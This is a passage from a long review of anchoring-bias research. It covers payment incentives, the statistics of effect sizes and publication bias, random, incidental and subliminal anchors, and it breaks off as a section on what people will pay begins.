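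Load probably strengthens anchoring somewhat, although the case depends heavily on one large experiment. The researchers concluded that their results as a whole fitted insufficient adjustment better than selective accessibility. The results also fitted what they call the noise account, in which anchors have more influence when people have only a vague idea of the answer. The failure to find any effect of time pressure is a reason for caution about the conclusion favoring insufficient adjustment.

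### Does it help to pay people for accuracy?

The meta-analysis and the preregistered experiment differ most clearly on incentives. Schley and Weingarten's meta-analysis found smaller effects in studies with incentives, but in the experiment incentives made little or no difference. The randomised evidence therefore supports Chapman and Johnson's view that payment does little to reduce anchoring.

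Differences between academic fields could explain the discrepancy. Psychologists often ask hypothetical questions, while experimental economists usually pay their participants, as Enke, Gneezy and colleagues point out in *Cognitive Biases* (2023). Economists have also tested whether dice rolls affect the prices people ask for goods. Random anchors such as these tend to have weaker effects whether or not participants are paid. If paid studies use random anchors more often, they will show less anchoring on average even if payment itself doesn't reduce it.

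Another possibility is that the usual payments are too small to matter. Enke and colleagues tested this with 1,236 university students in Nairobi, where they could afford to offer more than a month's income. Each student first worked on one kind of problem without pay, then on a different kind for a maximum bonus randomly set at either $1.30 or $130. The experiment covered four biases, including anchoring, and had six types of task.

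The larger bonus made students spend about 40 per cent more time on their answers, so they seem to have tried harder. But their performance improved significantly on only one task, a test of whether people can resist an obvious but wrong answer, and not on the anchoring task. The researchers had also asked 68 economists and economics students to predict the results. On average, they expected performance to improve by 25 per cent when payments rose from nothing to the standard level, and by another 25 per cent when they rose from standard to very high.

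The Nairobi results make it hard to argue that anchoring is just a product of low stakes and careless answers. Higher stakes could still help modestly, because the researchers could exclude only improvements of more than 3 to 18 percentage points, depending on the task.

These experiments concern questions with a correct answer. Choices about what to buy may be different, because the buyer has to live with the result. *Anchors on prices of consumer goods only hold when decisions are hypothetical* reports that anchoring does not hold when the decisions are real. If that is right, real stakes are important in that setting.

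### Why might extra effort fail?

Epley and Gilovich (2005), in *When Effortful Thinking Influences Judgmental Anchoring*, argued that whether payment or a warning reduces anchoring depends on where the anchor comes from. In their account, people who supply their own anchor adjust away from it deliberately, so payment or a warning can make them adjust further. An anchor supplied by the experimenter instead biases what people think about, and trying harder does not help. However, Röseler and co-authors examined both kinds of anchor and found no evidence that a warning reduced the effect of either.

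Simmons, LeBoeuf and Nelson (2010), in *The Effect of Accuracy Motivation on Anchoring and Adjustment*, proposed a simpler explanation. They showed that people are typically unsure which way to adjust from an anchor someone else has given them, so they often come to believe that their first adjustment went too far. Someone who thinks harder may then move back towards the anchor as easily as away from it, and the two corrections can cancel out.

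The problem is less likely to arise when people supply the anchor themselves. Someone who guesses the freezing point of vodka by starting from that of water already knows that the answer is lower. If this explanation is right, payment should help mainly when people know which way to adjust.

Knowing which side of the anchor the answer lies on is not enough by itself to prevent anchoring. The Many Labs participants knew the side, and the anchors still had very large effects on their estimates. The preregistered experiment also found that this information helped little or not at all on average. But payment could still help people who have the information, even if neither does much alone.

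## Why is the size of the effect hard to state?

The average effect of g = 0.825 depends on how susceptible people are to anchors and on researchers' choices about which statistic to report, where to put the anchors, how to collect the answers and which studies to combine. Some of these choices can double the apparent effect, and a few can reverse it.

### One shift, two values of d

Because d depends on how widely answers spread, it can make one group look more susceptible than another even if the anchors moved both equally. Suppose kitchen fitters and passers-by guess the cost of a new kitchen, and in both groups the guesses average £2,000 higher after a high anchor than after a low one. The fitters' guesses have a standard deviation of £2,000, so their d is 1.0. The passers-by disagree more, with a standard deviation of £4,000, so their d is 0.5.

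Comparing people who know a lot with people who know little is complicated because d divides the shift in guesses by their spread. Knowledge usually brings guesses closer together, which raises d for a given shift. If d is still smaller among knowledgeable people, the anchors must have moved their guesses much less in pounds or miles.

Researchers also differ in which standard deviation they use. In one experiment by Röseler and colleagues, 180 people estimated the lengths of six rivers, three with a high anchor and three with a low one. Their estimates averaged 1,567 km more for the high-anchor rivers, although the two sets of rivers were about equally long. The researchers divided this difference by the standard deviation of the participants' individual differences, which gave 1.18. That figure is not directly comparable with a d from two separate groups. If answers vary equally under both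 anchors, the two are related as follows:

d from individual differences = d from separate groups ÷ √(2 × (1 − r))

Here r is the correlation between a person's answers under the two anchors. The first figure is about 1.6 times the second if r is 0.8, and about 0.8 times the second if r is 0.2.

### The Many Labs puzzle

The Many Labs project seemed to find much stronger anchoring than the 1995 Berkeley study it replicated. The original d was 0.93, while the replication gave values from 1.17 to 2.42, and Klein and colleagues listed anchoring among the effects that the original studies had underestimated. But the gap between the high-anchor and low-anchor answers was smaller in the replication on all four questions:

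| Question | Gap in the original (medians) | Gap in Many Labs (means) | d in Many Labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babies born per day in the United States | 39,000 | 23,500 | 2.42 |
| Height of Mount Everest | 34,550 feet | 22,700 feet | 2.23 |
| Population of Chicago | 4,450,000 | 1,970,000 | 1.79 |
| Distance from San Francisco to New York | 1,400 miles | 1,140 miles | 1.17 |

The comparison is rough because it sets medians against means. Still, it gives no sign that the anchors had become more powerful.

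Part of the explanation is that the 0.93 corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.42 across all 15 original questions, not just these four. It covers all 15 because the 1995 article did not contain enough information to calculate an effect for each one. Klein and colleagues also say that the original had a test-retest design, which is an odd description because different students saw the high and low anchors.

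The other part of the difference is probably the spread of the answers. For Mount Everest, the gap of 22,700 feet and d of 2.23 in Many Labs imply a standard deviation of about 10,200 feet. If d for that question really was 0.93 in the original study, the standard deviation there would have been about 37,000 feet. That larger spread would explain how a gap one and a half times as large as the one in Many Labs produced a d less than half as large.

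The change in wording could account for both the smaller gaps and the smaller spread. The Berkeley students in the high-anchor group judged whether Chicago had more or fewer than five million people. Their median estimate was 5.05 million, so at least half guessed above the anchor. The Many Labs participants were told that the population was below five million, so anyone who believed this had to guess lower. A true upper limit removes the largest guesses, which reduces the high-anchor group's average and the spread of its answers. Without the original standard deviations, nobody can check how much of the puzzle this explains.

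### Moving the anchors apart

The anchoring index avoids the problem of spread but has a different weakness. Suppose people without an anchor guess, on average, that a lighthouse has 300 steps, with a standard deviation of 100. One researcher uses moderate anchors and another uses extreme ones. For simplicity, assume that means and medians are equal and that the anchors do not change the spread.

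| | Moderate anchors | Extreme anchors |
|---|---|---|
| Low and high anchor | 250 and 350 | 50 and 550 |
| Average estimates | 275 and 325 | 240 and 360 |
| Difference between estimates | 50 | 120 |
| d | 50 ÷ 100 = 0.5 | 120 ÷ 100 = 1.2 |
| Anchoring index | 50 ÷ 100 = 0.5 | 120 ÷ 500 = 0.24 |

The extreme anchors more than double d and halve the index. They move people further, but over a smaller share of the available distance.

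Results that look contradictory can therefore agree. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* found that more extreme anchors produced larger effects, while Chapman and Johnson found that the most extreme lottery ticket prices had a smaller effect in proportion to their size. As in the lighthouse example, a more extreme anchor can have a larger total effect but a smaller one relative to its size.

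Researchers choose anchors in different ways, so part of the variation between studies comes from the anchors themselves. The percentile method of Jacowitz and Kahneman would solve this problem if everyone used it, but many researchers use other methods.

### One anchor or two?

With the moderate anchors, the low-anchor group guessed 25 fewer steps than the control group, which had no anchor, and the high-anchor group guessed 25 more. Each anchor group differs from the control group by 0.25 standard deviations, but the two differ from each other by 0.5, the sum of the two shifts.

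The effect of 0.825 standard deviations in *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* appears to come from comparing high anchors with low ones. In everyday life, people often see only one anchor, such as an asking price. If high and low anchors contribute equally, one anchor would shift estimates by about 0.41 standard deviations, below the usual threshold for a medium effect. Experiments on legal decisions likewise show larger effects, on average, when they have no control group.

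The two shifts are not always equal. In the Berkeley question about the Mississippi, the median was 800 miles without an anchor, 300 with an anchor of 70 miles, and 1,500 with an anchor of 2,000 miles. The high anchor moved the median by more miles (700 against 500), but the low anchor moved it by a larger share of the distance to the anchor, with an index of 0.68 against 0.58. The index for both anchors together is 0.62, so adding the second anchor does not inflate the index as it does d.

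### Skewed answers and typing errors

When people can type any number, a few type enormous ones. Guesses at a population or a distance cannot go below zero but have no upper limit, so their distribution usually has a long tail to the right. The mean and the standard deviation are both very sensitive to that tail.

In the lighthouse example, suppose that each group has 100 people and that somebody in the low-anchor group types 27,500 instead of 275. The group's mean rises from 275 to about 547, above the high-anchor group's 325. The pooled standard deviation rises from 100 to about 1,900, and d falls from 0.5 to −0.12. One typing error makes a medium anchoring effect look like a small effect in the opposite direction, although the medians hardly change.

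Researchers can reduce the problem by using medians, taking logarithms or converting each estimate into a percentile of the calibration group. They can also discard extreme answers, but then they have to decide what counts as extreme.

Fixing the limits beforehand is safer. In another of their experiments, Röseler and colleagues announced in advance that they would accept heights between 5 and 500 metres for the tallest redwood and speeds between 5 and 80 km/h for a house cat. They excluded 15 people who gave at least one answer outside these limits. Such limits still affect d, but researchers cannot adjust them to get the result they want. Exclusions can also matter when nobody has made an error, for instance when negotiation researchers leave out pairs who failed to reach a deal.

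### Can a different way of answering remove the effect?

The river and redwood experiments are among the four in which Röseler and colleagues used time limits to test the theory of insufficient adjustment. In their version of the theory, people adjust in steps, so those with less time should take fewer steps and stay closer to the anchor.

| Task | Participants | Time limit | How people answered | Anchoring effect |
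|---|---|---|---|---|
| River lengths | 180 | 2 minutes for 30 rivers, or none | Typed a number | Large |
| Distances between cities | 290 | 4 to 22 seconds each | Clicked on a line | Reversed |
| Number of letters on a screen | 60 | 1 second each, or none | Chose one of two numbers | Not significant |
| Three of the Berkeley questions | 368 | 7 seconds each, or none | Typed a number | Large |

Time pressure had no significant effect on anchoring in any of the four experiments. In the river task, the gap between high-anchor and low-anchor estimates was 1,629 km with the time limit and 1,507 km without it. The pooled correlation between time pressure and the strength of anchoring was 0.02, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.045 to 0.086.

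The test has some weaknesses. People in a hurry may adjust in faster steps rather than fewer, and in the city task everybody had to click during the last two seconds, however long they had spent thinking. Röseler and colleagues nevertheless rejected the idea that people keep adjusting in one direction as time passes. They suggest that people may adjust too far and then turn back, in which case extra time would not reliably take them further from the anchor.

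The most important finding about the size of the anchoring effect is that it disappeared in the two tasks where people did not type a number. In the city task, each hint gave a true upper or lower limit, set 40 per cent above or below the real distance. For cities 411 km apart, some people were told that the distance was more than about 247 km, and others that it was less than about 575 km. They then marked their estimate by clicking on a line from 0 to 1,300 km. The average estimate was about 626 km after the low hint and 442 km after the high one, which is the opposite of anchoring.

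Röseler and colleagues suggest that people moved too far from the anchor, perhaps because a number marked on a scale can push nearby answers away. A simpler explanation is that people drifted towards the middle of the range the anchor left open, which they could see because they answered on a line with visible ends. After "more than 247 km", the middle of the remaining line is at about 774 km, and after "less than 575 km", it is at about 288 km, so anyone who drifts towards the middle will give a higher answer after the lower anchor. Many Labs also gave people true bounds, but those people typed their answers without seeing such a line, and they gave higher answers after higher anchors.

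The score that the researchers had planned to use in the city task illustrates another problem of measurement:

adjustment = |anchor − estimate| ÷ |true value − anchor|

A score of 0 means the person repeated the anchor, and 1 usually means they got the right answer. The average was 1.29. Because the formula ignores direction, it also counts an answer on the wrong side of the anchor as adjustment. A group whose answers are widely scattered around the anchor will get a high score even if its average answer is exactly the anchor. *The Trouble with Deviation Scores* uses simulations and reanalyses of anchoring studies to show that such scores don't separate a shift in people's answers from a change in their spread, and often give the wrong result. In the city task, the raw estimates confirm that the effect reversed.

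In the letter task, participants saw a screen full of the letters "b" and "d" for two seconds, then chose between the true number of b's and a wrong number, which was closer to the hint if they had seen one. The researchers' statistical model implies that, without a time limit, people were right about 59 per cent of the time with no hint and 57 per cent with one. With a time limit, the figures were 64 and 55 per cent. These differences were in the direction the theory predicts but were not statistically significant. The researchers had planned for 100 participants and got only 60, so they could easily have missed a modest effect.

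A choice between two numbers can also hide a shift in someone's estimate that a typed answer would reveal. Suppose the screen shows 60 b's and the choice is between 60 and 40. Someone whose impression falls from 58 to 52 because of the hint will still choose 60, so the experiment will record no anchoring. The task also differed from ordinary anchoring questions because people had just seen what they were judging. These two experiments show that anchoring can depend on the procedure, but they changed too many things at once to show which change mattered.

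### What if weak results stay unpublished?

Suppose the true value of d is 0.2 and researchers run many experiments with 20 people in each group. A result is statistically significant only if the observed d is at least 0.64. If journals accepted only significant results in the expected direction, every published effect would be at least three times the true one.

Publication bias is a much smaller problem when the true effect is large. With a true d of 0.8 and 100 people per group, nearly every experiment gives a significant result, so there are few nonsignificant results to leave unpublished. Publication bias therefore probably distorts the evidence less for standard general-knowledge questions than for kinds of anchoring where the effect is weak or absent.

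Statisticians often look for publication bias with a funnel plot, a graph that places each result horizontally by the size of the effect and vertically by its precision. Large studies appear near the top, close to the average, while small studies scatter widely at the bottom. If no results are missing, the dots should form a roughly symmetrical upside-down funnel. If small studies with weak results were not published, there will be a gap at the bottom on the weak-effect side.

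Egger's test checks statistically whether the less precise studies report larger effects. Another method, trim and fill, estimates how many dots are missing, adds them as mirror images of existing ones and recalculates the average.

A lopsided funnel can have innocent causes, though. Researchers who expect a strong effect can make do with fewer participants, so the smaller studies may really have larger effects. The arithmetic of d also produces some asymmetry by itself, because the standard error of d, which measures its imprecision, depends on d:

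standard error of d ≈ √( (n₁ + n₂) ÷ (n₁ × n₂) + d² ÷ (2 × (n₁ + n₂)) )

With 20 people in each group, the standard error of d is about 0.32 when d is 0 and 0.39 when d is 2. Larger effects therefore appear lower in the funnel plot than smaller ones from studies of the same size.

Selection models instead assume that a study's chance of publication depends on its statistical significance, and they estimate the strength of that dependence from the published results. If a non-significant result is only a quarter as likely to be published as a significant one, then for every non-significant result in print there are probably three more that would have been published had they been significant. The model adjusts its estimate of the average effect for these missing results.

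Schley and Weingarten changed their description of how correcting for publication bias affected their estimate of anchoring. The preprint, *50 Years of Anchoring*, reported "only a small reduction" in the effect. The published article, *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, cites funnel-plot methods and selection models, and reports "extensive publication bias" and an effect that remains large. The uncorrected averages in the two versions are almost identical, at 0.824 and 0.825.

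The two descriptions are compatible, because many studies can be missing without changing the average much. But neither abstract gives the size of the corrected effect. If "large" means at least 0.8, the correction was tiny, but researchers often use the word more loosely, so it is safer to treat 0.825 as the top of a plausible range for the average than as its middle.

Even a corrected figure would depend on the assumptions of the correction method. *Modeling Heterogeneity in Meta-Analyses* reports simulations in which a common selection model gave biased estimates when the true effects did not follow a single bell curve, for example when some were zero and others were not. Anchoring effects may well follow such a pattern, since the literature includes strong effects in some conditions and weak or absent effects in others.

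Researchers can avoid some of this uncertainty by publishing everything they run. Röseler and colleagues state that their four experiments are all the studies they have done on anchoring with a manipulation of time. Many Labs also reported its results whether or not the findings replicated. Strong anchoring effects appear in unfiltered results like these too, though such results don't show how many older studies are missing.

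### Combining results that are not independent

A single experiment often produces several effect sizes. Many Labs asked four anchoring questions in 36 samples, so a meta-analyst could count it as one study, four questions or 144 results. The choice affects the project's weight in the average and how precise the average appears.

Results from the same participants are not independent. If a group happens to contain many people who guess high, it may guess high on every question. For k equally precise results with a correlation of ρ between their errors, the standard error of the average is:

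standard error of average = standard error of one result × √( (1 + (k − 1) × ρ) ÷ k )

With six questions and a correlation (ρ) of 0.5 between their results, the correct standard error is almost twice what treating the results as independent would give. Asking the same people six questions is therefore much less informative than running six separate experiments.

A three-level model deals with this by separating variation between results within a study from variation between studies. Robust variance estimation calculates the uncertainty from how much whole studies disagree. Schley and Weingarten cite both techniques. They can keep an average from looking more precise than it is, but they cannot make it meaningful when the studies differ greatly.

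In the four experiments by Röseler and colleagues, the anchoring effect depended on how people gave their answers. It was strong whenever they typed them, reversed when they clicked on a line and not detectable when they chose between two numbers. Pooling the experiments gave an average effect of r = 0.191, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.211 to 0.594. On its own, this average suggests a weak and uncertain effect, but it does not describe any of these results well.

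### Is a large effect a common one?

Suppose an anchor raises the average guess about the lighthouse by 20 steps. It may have raised everyone's guess by 20, or raised one person's guess in five by 100 and left the others unchanged. The average effect is the same, but the anchor affected everyone in the first case and only 20 per cent of people in the second. Vuorre, Kay and Bolger (2026), in *Communicating causal effect heterogeneity*, recommend thinking of an effect as a distribution across people, with both an average and a spread.

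A standard anchoring experiment cannot easily distinguish these cases, because each person sees only one anchor per question and nobody knows what that person would otherwise have guessed. Asking each person many questions would help if susceptibility were a stable trait. However, most tests of susceptibility give unreliable scores, and it is unclear what the more reliable ones measure.

The overlap between groups doesn't show what share of people anchoring affects either. At a g of 0.825, about 80 per cent of the high-anchor group will guess higher than the low-anchor average. That figure would be 80 per cent even if the anchors had moved every person by the same amount, because some people would have guessed very low without them.

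The average also depends on which tasks researchers choose to study. If anchoring had a g of 1.0 in one kind of task and 0.1 in another, the average would be 0.82 when 80 per cent of experiments used the first kind and 0.28 when 80 per cent used the second. People would be equally susceptible in both cases.

Psychologists have good reasons to choose tasks where anchoring is easy to see. They ask about quantities that few people know, make sure everybody notices the anchor and set the anchors far apart. Everyday judgements often lack these features. People may know roughly what something costs, ignore the numbers around them or see several numbers, some of which would raise their estimate and others lower it.

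To measure how common anchoring is in daily life, researchers would need a representative sample of everyday judgements. They would also need to know how often a possible anchor was present and what people would have decided without it. Studies of courts, shops and workplaces come closer to this than quiz questions do, but in records of real decisions the effect of an anchor can be hard to separate from other causes. For example, a house with a high asking price may sell for more because the price anchored the buyer, or because the house is better.

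## Do plainly irrelevant numbers shift estimates?

Numbers that people know to be random can shift their estimates of fact if they have to think about the numbers, but numbers that merely happen to be nearby have little or no effect. Anchoring is therefore not limited to cases where people take the number for a hint, which might seldom occur outside a questionnaire, but nor does it arise from every number they see on a bus, receipt or clock.

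### The anchor as a hint

According to the inference account of anchoring, people treat an anchor as a hint. This account draws on the philosopher Paul Grice, who argued that listeners expect whatever a speaker mentions to be relevant. Chapman and Johnson point out that, if this account were right, anchoring would be little more than a "demand effect", in which participants go along with what the experimenter seems to want.

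An essay on the forum LessWrong, *is anchoring a reliable cognitive bias*, illustrates anchoring with aliens who ask an abducted human whether they first built their ship's drive more or less than 40 million years ago. Even someone who knew all about the bias would use that figure to guess the drive's age, because they would have no other information.

The essay treats this as Bayesian reasoning, in which people combine what they already believe (their prior) with new evidence and give more weight to whichever is more precise. If the uncertainty in both follows a bell curve, the result is:

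new estimate = first estimate + w × (anchor − first estimate)

w = s₁² ÷ (s₁² + s₂²)

Here s₁ is the standard deviation of the prior, which describes how unsure the person is initially, and s₂ describes how far from the truth the person expects the anchor to be.

Suppose two people both think that an opera house has about 1,000 seats. An experimenter asks them whether it has more or fewer than 2,000. Both expect such a number to be within about 300 of the truth, so s₂ is 300. One is a tourist who has only walked past the building and has a vague prior, with an s₁ of 600, so w is 0.8 and the estimate rises to 1,800. The other is a regular visitor with a firm prior and an s₁ of 100, so w is 0.1 and the estimate rises only to 1,100. Neither has made a mistake, given what they assumed about the experimenter.

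In this example, w equals the anchoring index for one anchor, so even a very high index can come from sound reasoning.

The inference account explains why anchors have less effect on people who know more, and the essay uses it to explain why anchoring varied so much between the Many Labs questions. But the effect of knowledge cannot show which explanation is right, because the theory of insufficient adjustment also predicts weaker anchoring among people who know more. People who know little find a wide range of answers plausible, so if they adjust from the anchor only to the near edge of that range, they stop far from its middle.

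Random anchors provide a better test because people who know that a number came from chance have no reason to expect it to be near the truth. In the formula, s₂ becomes very large and w falls to nearly zero. Any effect of such a number counts against the inference account, at least as a complete explanation. Absurd anchors are also hard to explain this way, since nobody could take the year 1215 as a serious hint about when Einstein first visited the United States.

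### Numbers that people know are random

Bahník's slot-machine experiment is a good test because participants generated the anchors themselves. Their estimates still rose by roughly 0.23 metres for each extra metre of anchor. The increase would have been zero if they had treated the numbers as irrelevant.

In *A New Look at Anchoring Effects*, Wilson, Houston and colleagues (1996) gave students an identification number and told them it was randomly chosen. One group judged whether their identification number was higher or lower than the number of physicians in the local Yellow Pages, then estimated the number of physicians. Their estimates were much higher than those of a control group without an identification number. The correlation was 0.48, which corresponds to a d of about 1.1.

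In a later experiment with 408 students, some also read a warning that large numbers in people's heads raise their answers to later questions. Students warned before making the comparison gave mean estimates of between 487 and 539 physicians, depending on the version of the warning, compared with 219 in the control group. The warned students had little reason to use the number as a clue, since they had just read that it would distort their answers.

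But participants may not believe an experimenter who says a number is random. Students who doubted this in the first experiment would have been right, because all the identification numbers were between 1928 and 1935.

Chapman and Johnson asked participants in two experiments whether the anchors were informative. In one, which used anchors based on social security numbers, about 34 per cent said they were, according to the LessWrong essay. Yet the correlation between anchor and answer was four times weaker among them than among the rest, the opposite of what the inference account predicts. The other experiment found the reverse, so beliefs about the anchor do not reliably predict its effect.

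### A digit from one's own phone number

*Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (Lewis, Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) reports seven preregistered studies with 5,279 participants. The studies used the last digit of each participant's own phone number, which participants had no reason to think the experimenter had rigged. The digit was not the anchor. In most of the studies, the anchor was an expert's prediction, which participants had good reason to rely on, and the digit determined how far they could move away from it.

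In the fifth study, 1,165 people predicted the total points in upcoming basketball games. They saw an expert prediction, such as 206, and could change it by no more than six points plus the last digit of their phone number. Someone whose number ended in 0 had to answer between 200 and 212, while someone whose number ended in 9 could answer between 191 and 221. People with the tightest limit moved the full six points 44 per cent of the time, while those with the loosest limit moved at least six points 57 per cent of the time.

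People with the six-point limit were less likely to move six points from the expert's prediction than people with the 15-point limit, although the bonus for accuracy gave them more reason to do so. The bonus rewarded the closest answer that a person's limit allowed. If the expert predicted 200, an answer of 206 would earn the bonus under the six-point limit whenever the teams scored 206 or more. Under the 15-point limit, it would earn the bonus only if they scored exactly 206.

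Lewis and colleagues explain this by extremeness aversion, a reluctance to give answers that feel extreme. A change of six points feels extreme when it is the largest allowed, but moderate when 15 points are possible. They suggest that ordinary anchors similarly make distant values feel extreme. The theory of insufficient adjustment does not predict the result, because a limit doesn't change which answer first seems plausible.

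Scale distortion might explain the difference if people were comparing their answers with the ends of the permitted range. To test this, the researchers showed all 1,186 participants in their sixth study the same row of numbers and varied only which numbers had a button to click. The difference was larger than before. People moved at least five points 19 per cent of the time when the limit was five, and 39 per cent of the time when it was 14.

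In the seventh study, which had no limits, 1,232 people predicted the number of hits in a baseball game. They first said whether the total would be within a certain distance of the expert's prediction, with the distance set by the last digit of their phone number. Those who considered a distance of one hit then changed the prediction by 2.82 hits on average, and those who considered nine changed it by 4.03.

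This could also be ordinary anchoring, with the phone digit as an anchor for the size of the change. Raising the digit by eight raised the average change by 1.21 hits, an anchoring index of about 0.15 using means instead of medians. Either way, participants had to pass a test showing they understood where the digit came from, so they are very unlikely to have taken it as a hint. Lewis and colleagues report the same result from a supplementary study in which the anchor itself was plainly uninformative.

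### Numbers that nobody asks people to consider

In all of these studies, people had to do something with the number. In daily life, people are rarely asked a question about the stray numbers they see. Wilson and colleagues tested whether an uninformative number could shift an estimate even if nobody asked people to compare the two, an effect they called basic anchoring. Their tests included the cancer experiment and the experiment about physicians and the United Nations.

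In the United Nations experiment, 116 students drew slips of paper from a bag. Each slip either had the number 1,930 on it or excused the student from the comparison. The true number of countries was 159. The anchor affected only students who said they knew little about the subject. Among them, the correlation between seeing the anchor and giving a high estimate was 0.37 in the version that compared it with the number of countries and 0.25 in the version that compared it with the number of physicians. The second figure matters for basic anchoring, but it comes from only about 30 students, and a correlation in a sample that small has to reach about 0.35 to be statistically significant.

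The experiment with identification numbers gives better evidence, because 549 students took part. All the students with a number copied it from a sticky note. One group then compared it with the number of physicians, as described above, while the others only checked something about the number itself:

| What students checked | Correlation with estimates of physicians |
|---|---|
| Whether the ink was red or blue | 0.16 |
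| Whether the number was greater than 1920 or 1940 | 0.29 |
| Whether it was higher or lower than the number of physicians | 0.48 |

Wilson and colleagues took this as evidence that a number anchors people's estimates only if they pay attention to it. The results broadly support this, but it is odd that students who checked the colour of the ink differed significantly from the control group while students who checked whether their number had four digits did not. Noticing a colour takes no more attention than counting digits.

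The cancer experiment is weaker evidence than its frequent appearance in reviews suggests. The correlation between the numbers and estimates of future cancer cases was 0.19, which was only just statistically significant. The numbers had no significant effect on answers to the four other health questions in the same questionnaire. Wilson and colleagues suggest that the students' answers to the cancer question may have competed with the anchor in memory. If so, an incidental number might affect one estimate but not later ones, which would limit its influence in daily life.

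Noel Brewer and Gretchen Chapman expressed their doubts in the title of a 2002 paper, *The Fragile Basic Anchoring Effect*. *What Stimuli Are Necessary for Anchoring Effects to Occur?* (Onuki, Honda and Ueda, 2021) also gives reason for doubt. In five experiments with 493 people, the researchers found no anchoring when they presented a number by itself. Anchoring required words that connected the number with the thing people were judging.

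These experiments had about 100 participants each on average. With two groups of 50, a researcher would have only about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect as small as the one for ink colour. The results therefore don't rule out a weak effect of numbers that people have just handled.

### Jersey numbers and product names

Critcher and Gilovich (2008), in *Incidental environmental anchors*, went further and used numbers that were just part of the scene. In one study, participants saw a picture of an American football player and judged how likely he was to tackle the opposing quarterback in his next game. His jersey number was 54 in some pictures and 94 in others, and people who saw 94 thought the tackle more likely. In another, participants predicted the sales of a smartphone called either the P17 or the P97, and those given the P97 predicted higher sales. That effect was modest (d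 = 0.30), but if it were real, the numbers on shirts, signs and packaging could be influencing people's estimates all the time.

FORRT's *Incidental environmental anchors*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists two attempts to repeat this research, both of which failed. The larger, in *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018), repeated the smartphone study and found a d of 0.04, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.01 to 0.09. An interval this narrow requires more than 5,000 participants, and it makes an effect even a third as large as the original unlikely.

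In the other attempt, *Do Incidental Environmental Anchors Bias Consumers’ Price Estimations?*, David Shanks and colleagues (2020) ran three studies of price estimates using Critcher and Gilovich's method and found no significant effect of incidental numbers. They found strong anchoring with the standard procedure, so a general resistance to anchors cannot explain the failure. They concluded that anchoring happens only when people have to think explicitly about the anchor.

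An earlier meta-analysis estimated the effect of incidental anchors at a d of about 0.40, even after correcting for publication bias. *Incidental Anchoring Bites the Dust* (2021), a blog post about replicability, reanalysed almost the same studies but used the test on which each study had based its claim. About 73 per cent of these tests were significant, but many only just. A statistical model based on this pattern estimated an expected success rate of 6 per cent, barely above the 5 per cent that chance alone would produce.

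After a correction for publication bias, the average correlation was about 0.04, which corresponds to a d of about 0.08. The estimate is so imprecise that a d of 0.3 is still within its margin of error, so the Many Labs 2 result is the stronger evidence. The post's conclusion that there is no support for the idea that irrelevant numbers can bias judgements goes too far, because the slot-machine numbers and the phone digits were also irrelevant, although they differed in that people had to use them.

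One of the few results that survived the reanalysis came from an auction of 1,477 classic cars, where a higher price for one car was associated with a higher price for the next (d of about 0.2). But bidders had just watched the earlier sale and might reasonably have taken its price as a sign of how the auction was going, so that price may have been relevant in a way that a number on a football shirt is not.

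Incidental anchors can look far more powerful in informal demonstrations. A reader of the LessWrong essay describes a forecasting workshop where about 12 people estimated the probability of an event. Half of their sheets had a large number in the top corner, where a page number might go, and half had a small one. The average estimate was roughly ten times higher in the group with the large number than in the group with the small one. With only about six people in each group, one or two high guesses could produce such a gap by chance.

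### Numbers too brief to see

If a number could anchor people's estimates without their noticing it, the inference account could not explain the effect, because people cannot take an unnoticed number as a hint. Two studies from the mid-2000s reported such subliminal anchoring, but under conflicting conditions. Thomas Mussweiler and Birte Englich found it when people took their time, while Marianne Reitsma-van Rooijen and Dancker Daamen found it only when people had to answer quickly. In *Evidence against subliminal anchoring*, Röseler, Schütz and colleagues (2021) tried to resolve the contradiction by repeating both studies with preregistered plans.

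Mussweiler and Englich asked participants to concentrate on a string of letters for a minute while thinking about the average price of a mid-range car. During that minute, a number appeared on the screen ten times for 33 milliseconds each. Across this experiment and a similar one about the average temperature in Germany, the effect size was d = 0.69, but only 76 people took part in the two.

In the replication, the number was €10,000 for some participants and €40,000 for others. With 165 people in the analysis, the study was almost certain to detect an effect of the original size. The mean estimate was about €24,400 after the low number and €19,400 after the high one. This difference was the opposite of what anchoring predicts, but it was not statistically significant. A few very high guesses, up to €300,000, distorted these means. Without them, the means were almost equal, at about €21,100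 and €20,800.

One weakness of the test is that some participants may have seen the hidden numbers. Some took it at home, and when the researchers later asked people to identify the numbers, they got 5.73 out of 10 right on average, slightly better than guessing. Seeing the numbers could have strengthened the effect, but Röseler and colleagues point out that people who noticed them could also have felt manipulated and overcorrected.

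In their second replication, Röseler and colleagues flashed the number 10 or 90 for only 17 milliseconds while participants judged whether strings of letters contained more capitals or more lower-case letters. Participants then estimated the probability that a plague of the lungs would return to India within a year. Reitsma-van Rooijen and Daamen had found anchoring among people under time pressure, but the replication showed no such effect, and if anything the pattern was the reverse.

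### Anchors on the wrong scale

Like the Toronto survey about cleaning up lakes, a study by Chapman and Johnson provides evidence that an anchor has to be on the same scale as the answer. They asked people how much they would want in return for giving up various consumer goods. Some answered in dollars and others in extra years of life. An anchor influenced answers only when both were in dollars or both were in years. This fits the inference account, because a sum of money is no hint about a number of years. It also fits the simpler idea that a number works as an anchor only if it comes to mind as a possible answer.

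The pooled evidence is similar. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* reports "reduced (or null)" effects for anchors that are incidental, random or on a different dimension from the estimate. The preregistered experiment in *50 Years of Anchoring* found the same for anchors on a different dimension.

A reduced effect and no effect have very different implications for daily life. For incidental numbers, the best evidence shows an effect close to zero. For random numbers that people have to consider, the effect is better described as reduced, based on the slot machine and phone digit results. The effect that remains when people know a number is random cannot come from taking it as a hint, so it needs another explanation, such as extremeness aversion or scale distortion.

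## Do arbitrary numbers change what people will pay?

In most experiments, people name higher prices after considering a higher arbitrary number, but the average effect is modest and some careful experiments have found none. People guessing the height of Mount Everest have reason to search for clues, and the anchor may look like one. But there is no correct value to look up when they decide what to pay for a box of chocolates, so they only need to know how much they want it.

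### Chocolates and social security numbers

The best-known experiment took place in the first class of a market research course at MIT. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, showed 55 business students six products with an average retail price of about $70, without mentioning any prices. The students first said whether they would buy each product for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number. They then stated the most they would pay for it.

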